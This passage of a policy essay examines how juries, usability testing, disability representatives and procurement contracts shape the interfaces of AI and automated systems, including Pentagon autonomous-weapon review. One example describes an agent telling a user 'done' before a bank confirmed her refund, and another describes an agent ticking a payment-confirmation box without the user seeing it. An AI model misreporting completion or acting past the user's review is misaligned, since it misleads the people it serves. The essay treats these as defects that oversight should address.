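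The Information Commissioner's Office wanted the answers for guidance it was writing with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The guidance appeared in May 2020, a little over a year after the juries met. It describes six types of explanation, including who is responsible for a decision and what data went into it. Organisations are meant to choose which to emphasise according to the setting and the effect on the person. The jurors' main finding, that the right explanation depends on the setting, therefore influenced an official document. But the guidance is not legally binding, and an organisation that follows it still makes most of the design choices itself.

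### Testing a form on the people who will read it

A regulator can also learn from people without asking for their opinions. In 2010 the US Congress told the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to merge the overlapping forms that borrowers received when they applied for a mortgage and when they closed on it. The forms were a kind of interface, since they determined what borrowers could notice about a loan before committing to it.

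The Bureau hired a firm of document designers, and from May 2011 it tested drafts in ten rounds in several cities. Each participant sat with an interviewer and thought aloud while working through a draft for an invented loan, for example to find the monthly payment or choose between two offers. The designers revised the draft between rounds. Lenders and mortgage brokers also took part, because they would have to fill in the forms. The Bureau also put drafts on its website and received more than 27,000 comments.

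The participants' mistakes shaped the design. Many of them confused the annual percentage rate, which includes certain fees, with the interest rate. Although experts value the annual percentage rate for comparing loans, the Bureau moved it from the first page to the third. The first page instead shows, with a yes or no for each, whether the loan amount, interest rate and monthly payment can increase after closing. A survey of borrowers' preferences would probably not have uncovered the confusion, because people who confuse two numbers don't know they're doing it.

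In 2013 the Bureau compared the new forms with the old ones in a study of 858 people at 20 locations. People using the new forms gave 29 per cent more correct answers to questions about the loan. The Bureau's own assessment in 2020 found further evidence that the forms helped borrowers find and compare information. It was less clear whether borrowers shopped around more, which was one of the forms' aims.

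The process does well against three of the four objections. Congress set the question, which kept lenders from choosing it. The process produced a finished design, down to the order of the boxes, and lenders had to use it from October 2015. But that was more than five years after Congress had asked for it. The ten rounds of testing took less than a year, and most of the remaining time went to writing the rule and letting lenders change their software.

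A regulator could test approval prompts the same way. It would show people a prompt and ask what the agent was about to do, whether that would delete anything, and whether they could undo it. This would expose prompts that display a command without its effect. But a borrower reads a mortgage form once, before one of the largest decisions of her life, while an agent's user may see 50 prompts in an afternoon. A user who understands a prompt at first may still approve it automatically hours later, so the test would have to include a long session with some harmful requests hidden in it.

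### Seats for people with disabilities

The US Access Board, which Congress created in 1973, gives some of the people affected by a design a vote on the requirements. Twelve of its 25 members represent federal departments and agencies, and the president appoints the other 13 from the public. The law requires a majority of those 13, at least seven, to have disabilities.

The Board writes standards for buildings, medical equipment and the information technology that federal agencies buy and use. It began its last major revision of the technology standards in 2006 by appointing an advisory committee of 41 organisations, including companies, disability groups and government bodies. The committee reported in 2008. The Board published drafts for comment in 2010 and 2011 and a formal proposal in 2015, held hearings, and issued the final standards in January 2017. Agencies had to comply a year later.

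For web pages and software, the Board adopted the existing Web Content Accessibility Guidelines from the body that develops technical standards for the web. The guidelines are specific enough to check, and some are directly relevant to cognitive automation. If a page sets a time limit, the user must normally be able to switch it off, adjust it or extend it. A page that relies on extensions must warn her and give her at least 20 seconds to respond with a simple action. If a page commits her to a payment or deletes her data, she must be able to reverse the step, have her entries checked for errors, or review and confirm them first. Accessibility campaigners therefore helped establish a version of "ask before you act" long before anyone asked a forum about AI agents.

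Reserved seats work well here partly because the members know things that designers tend to miss. Someone who uses a screen reader, which speaks the text on a screen aloud, knows that she would miss a warning signalled only by red text. The red timestamp in the invented triage requirement has this fault, and a blind or colour-blind nurse on the committee would probably have pointed it out. Members also serve for years, so they can learn the technical language and follow a requirement through every draft, whereas participants in a forum see neither the draft nor the product.

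The president chooses the public members, so the objection about sponsors applies here too, though less strongly. A few people also have to speak for a large and varied group. A member who is deaf may not know what an interface demands of someone with dementia. Anyone may end up waiting in an emergency department, so patients there have even less in common, and it is harder to say who could represent them than who could represent users of screen readers.

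Giving affected people a vote on the Board's requirements does not provide inspectors to check that agencies follow them. The requirements bind federal agencies, and people can complain or sue if an agency ignores them, but compliance is poor. The first government-wide assessment, for the 2023 financial year, found that fewer than 30 per cent of the agencies' most-viewed pages, documents and other items fully met the standards.

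The process was also slow. In 2017 the Board adopted the 2008 edition of the web guidelines, and a newer edition came out five months after agencies had to comply. The rule on confirming payments assumes that the person herself is looking at the page. An agent that fills in the form for her can also tick the confirmation box, so the page can meet the requirement without her ever seeing it.

### Faster ways to hear from people

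AI might shorten the wait if it could predict what a forum would conclude. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested this against a 2017 deliberation in South Korea on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. For each of several language models, the researchers created 498 simulated participants from the survey answers of real ones. The simulated panels reproduced neither the real panel's initial opinions nor the way those opinions changed. A company that used such a panel to choose a default could attribute the model's output to the public.

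A less drastic shortcut is to have AI agents attend meetings on behalf of real people. In an experiment described in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), an agent interviews a person and then represents her in a discussion with other agents. This could make it practical to consult people before each major release. But much of the value of a forum comes from people hearing arguments they hadn't considered and changing their minds, and a person whose agent attends for her may miss that. She would at least need to see what the agent said in her name and be able to correct it.

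Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at the AI platform Hugging Face, suggests letting the public report problems with AI systems directly. In Harvard Gazette's *Who's in charge here?* (2026), he proposes that the government could free a company from liability for a reported problem if it fixes the problem within 60 days. Such reports concern the current product and are usually specific. For example, a user's complaint that the agent said "done" before the bank had confirmed her refund can be turned almost directly into a requirement. Users, rather than the company, would decide which problems to raise, and the release from liability would give the company a reason to fix them.

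The relief from liability would need limits. If it covered harm that had already happened, the person who lost her refund would bear the loss while everyone else benefited from the improvement. Reporting also depends on people noticing that something is wrong and knowing whom to tell. A patient whom the software ranked ninth when she should have been second can't see the ranking and will probably blame her long wait on a busy night.

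## Buyers who write interface requirements into contracts

A hospital that buys software for ranking its emergency queue can refuse to pay until the supplier provides a better screen, which patients can't demand themselves. The hospital doesn't have to wait for a law or a standard. If the buyer is large enough, the supplier may find it cheaper to give every customer the same improvement than to maintain two versions. Public bodies are among the largest buyers, and much of what they buy affects people who can't switch to another provider, such as benefit claimants.

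### From a principle to a contract clause

Public bodies often endorse human oversight in general terms but leave the interface out of the contract. According to *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026), the supplier then decides how staff can question or overrule the software. It may supply an override that staff can't use in practice because the screen is confusing or they have too little time.

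Abbasi and colleagues propose turning each principle into a requirement about how people interact with the system, then writing that requirement as one of three kinds of clause. A mandatory requirement sets a minimum for every bid, an evaluation criterion gives better designs more points, and an acceptance condition specifies how the buyer will test the product before using it. The requirements cover explanations, human control, users' competence and workload, records for auditors, and changes in the system's behaviour. To manage those changes, a buyer could insist on approving model updates and on users being told when the system starts to behave differently.

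There is little evidence for this method. Abbasi and colleagues derived it from earlier literature, did not test it in a real purchase, and describe no case in which a clause changed an interface. US federal agencies comply poorly with binding accessibility standards for the technology they buy, which is a reason for caution.

### One clause in six phases

Suppose a welfare office wants caseworkers to be able to reverse an automated benefit decision and see what the reversal changes. Abbasi and colleagues divide a purchase into six phases, and the office needs to work on the contract clause requiring this ability in each one. The details below are invented.

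The first phase is needs assessment, in which the office identifies where people must keep control before it decides what to automate. It traces one decision from start to finish. The software detects a rise in a claimant's earnings and stops her housing benefit. Overnight, this cancels Friday's payment, creates a debt for the previous six weeks, and sends her children's school a notice to end their free meals. Caseworkers explain that when they reverse such a decision in the current system, the payment resumes but the debt letter still goes out. The interview questions in MITRE's guide could help the office find problems like this.

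In the second phase, tender specification, the office writes down what it wants:

> The caseworker shall be able to reverse an automated decision from the screen on which it appears. Before she confirms, the screen shall list every payment, debt and notice that the reversal will change, and any that it cannot change. The screen shall mark a change as complete only when the system responsible for that change has confirmed it. The software shall record the original decision, the reversal and the reason.

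The third sentence rules out the defect of the valve light at Three Mile Island.

Supplier evaluation comes third. The office has the same eight caseworkers try each bidder's prototype on cases that the office, not the supplier, has chosen. The result then has to count for enough to affect who wins. Suppose the office gives 70 points for price, 10 for the interface and 20 for everything else, and calculates the price points as 70 × lowest bid / this bid. Supplier A scores 9 out of 10 for its interface and supplier B scores 4, and they tie on everything else. B bids €10 million and gets all 70 price points. A is 5 points ahead on the interface, so it ties with B when

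70 × 10 / P = 65

where P is A's bid in millions. This gives P ≈ 10.77, so an interface that scores more than twice as well wins only if it adds less than about 8 per cent to the price. With 50 points for price and 30 for the interface, A could charge up to 43 per cent more and still win. The weights therefore determine how much the office will pay for a better interface, and an official may set them by copying the last tender.

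The fourth phase is contracting. The office withholds a fifth of the price until the system passes its test. The supplier must give 30 days' notice of any update that affects decisions or the reversal screen, and must pay for a new test. If another company runs the payment system, the screen can't show that a payment has resumed unless that company's software sends a confirmation, so the office may have to change that company's contract too.

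Acceptance testing is fifth, and Abbasi and colleagues want it to use realistic scenarios and representative users:

> Thirty caseworkers who took no part in the design shall each reverse five decisions, including one for which a debt letter has already gone out. In at least 135 of the 150 reversals, the caseworker shall correctly state what the claimant will now receive and what remains to be done.

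The contract must also limit how often the supplier can retake the test. Suppose caseworkers would get only 85 per cent of reversals right in the long run. If the reversals are independent, the system has about a 5 per cent chance of reaching 135 in one test, but about a 40 per cent chance of reaching it at least once in ten tests (1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40). The office should therefore allow a retest only after the supplier has changed something.

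In the last phase, operational monitoring, the office reads the records each month. Reversals may fall because the software is making fewer mistakes or because caseworkers have stopped looking for them, so the office has a second caseworker re-examine a random sample of decisions that nobody reversed. It also asks some claimants whose decisions were reversed whether their money arrived.

### What the Pentagon requires of weapon interfaces

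The US Defense Department has had written interface requirements for autonomous weapons since 2012. The latest published version is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It binds the department's own staff, who may support only weapons that meet its standards, so it affects suppliers through what the department agrees to develop and buy. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further intervention once someone activates them, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected.

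The interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators", for example by showing which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform. It must also provide "transparent feedback on system status" and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The Department of Defense (2012) had already set almost the same three requirements, without the example and with "traceable" instead of "transparent". The 2023 text added a more substantial requirement, that relevant staff must be able to audit the technology and get an explanation of how it works. Scharre (2023), a defence analyst who annotated the new text, links this to the spread of deep learning, which often produces systems that are hard to explain.

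These demands are about as general as the aviation rule on flight decks, and they include no measure of understanding. They also refer only to trained operators. The department does the training, so it could make up for a confusing screen with a longer course, but operators lose skills they rarely use.

The interface is meant to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that this phrase has no clear definition. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the phrase does not require a human in the loop. A person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. The most important screen may therefore be the one the operator reads before launch, because she may have no later chance to correct a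 mistake.

### How officials review a weapon before its use

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it is fielded, or made available for operational use. Before development, the department's heads of policy and research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check that the design allows for human judgement and that plans for realistic testing exist. Before fielding, the head of acquisition replaces the head of research, and the three officials must verify that the interface meets the three demands about understanding, feedback and controls. They must also verify that the department has demonstrated that the interface, together with the training and operating procedures, lets people exercise appropriate judgement.

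Requiring a demonstration is better than accepting an assumption, which is what the aviation regulator did with the 737 MAX. But the Department of Defense does not specify in the directive how many operators must take part, what should go wrong during the test, or how many mistakes are too many. A working group advises the officials, and its members must all be federal employees or serving military personnel.

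The directive also requires the department to test changes made to a weapon after its initial operational testing, to make sure they have not weakened critical safety features. Senior officials must review the weapon again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures become substantially different from those they approved. A redesigned interface is not on that list, although it could change what an operator notices as much as a new algorithm would.

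Several kinds of weapon skip the senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against missiles and other incoming objects. These weapons must still meet the interface requirements, but they go through ordinary acquisition procedures for approval. Some are designed to stop attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, when operators have the least time to interpret a screen. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

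Outsiders know little about how the review works in practice, including whether officials have ever sent an interface back for redesign. DefenseScoop (2023) reports that in March 2019, more than six years after the first directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. DefenseScoop also found the department still quiet on the subject after the 2023 update.

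### Requirements that the buyer can rewrite

A buyer can impose or drop requirements quickly because it needs nobody else's agreement. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement by early December, though it may have issued one without publicity.

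The department's idea of the operator's job is also changing. In April 2026 it revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the new text describes humans as initiating actions in current practice, and envisages systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". A Pentagon official said a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If practice follows the doctrine, operators will need interfaces that help them notice a bad action and stop it in time, rather than interfaces for approving each one.

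Congress could make the requirements harder to remove. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would make the existing review a legal requirement. Liang reports that it would also require weapons to allow supervision and intervention, give controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of how they selected targets. The House committee's version leaves more for the Pentagon to decide. Neither had become law by mid-November, when Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the defence bill's prospects uncertain.

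The Pentagon is trying to buy autonomous weapons faster. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* describes a plan to bring robotics companies together with military units and choose which systems to keep based on how they perform in competitions, exercises and combat. Operators could then tell designers directly what confuses them, which may improve interfaces more than a review by senior officials would. But an interface that speeds up attacks could do well in a competition even if it makes wrong targets harder to notice, unless the organisers plant wrong targets and count how many the operators catch.

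### What limits a buyer's power

Buyers need human factors specialists to write and test these clauses, and a welfare office is unlikely to employ any. Even the largest buyers may cut back on testing. The Senate draft would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected, but Liang notes that the department's latest budget request cut that office's funding by two-thirds. A buyer without its own testers has to rely on the supplier's demonstration.

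A small buyer also has little bargaining power. A supplier with 300 customers won't redesign its reversal screen for one town, and the town may have to choose between the standard product and none. Small buyers could do better by issuing a joint tender or copying a larger buyer's clauses. But they can copy those clauses only if the larger buyer publishes them, and suppliers often want contracts kept confidential. The larger buyer could publish the interface requirements and test results without revealing the price, which would also let claimants and researchers check what the office had asked for.

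Updates can invalidate the buyer's tests. According to Mondaq, Trump's June memorandum calls for contract clauses that prevent any company from being able to disable or materially modify an AI system that national security agencies rely on. Such clauses would stop a supplier from quietly changing a model, but they could also delay a repair. The notice and retest in the welfare office's contract would be more flexible, provided the office has the staff to run the test. Recording which version made each decision would also help the office see whether reversals rose after an update. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that the Pentagon already requires similar records of the models its teams use to write software.

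A buyer with good contract clauses and enough staff may still not represent the people affected. Human Rights Watch (2023) called Directive 3000.09 an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and accountability concerns about autonomous weapons. The directive's review requires officials to check before development that a weapon's design and intended use account for risks to civilians near a target, but those civilians have no part in the review.

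A supplier may want limits that the buyer rejects. Anthropic sought contractual assurances that the US military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to monitor Americans, while the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, insisted that the military be allowed any use the Pentagon considered lawful. According to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), Anthropic sued after Trump tried to stop federal agencies from using its chatbot and Hegseth tried to label the company a supply chain risk. The dispute was about uses rather than interfaces, but in either case the people affected are not party to the contract and depend on one side to seek protections for them and the other to agree.

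The welfare office's interests may also conflict with those of its claimants. If its managers have to cut spending, they have little reason to make benefits easy to restore. The clause on reversals helps a claimant only after a caseworker reviews her case, and she might care more about a requirement that payments continue until then. That requirement would cost the office money whenever the software was right to stop a payment, so the office is unlikely to propose it. Under Green's scheme, the public or an elected body must approve an agency's case for using an algorithm. Claimants could therefore ask for the requirement before the office signed the contract.
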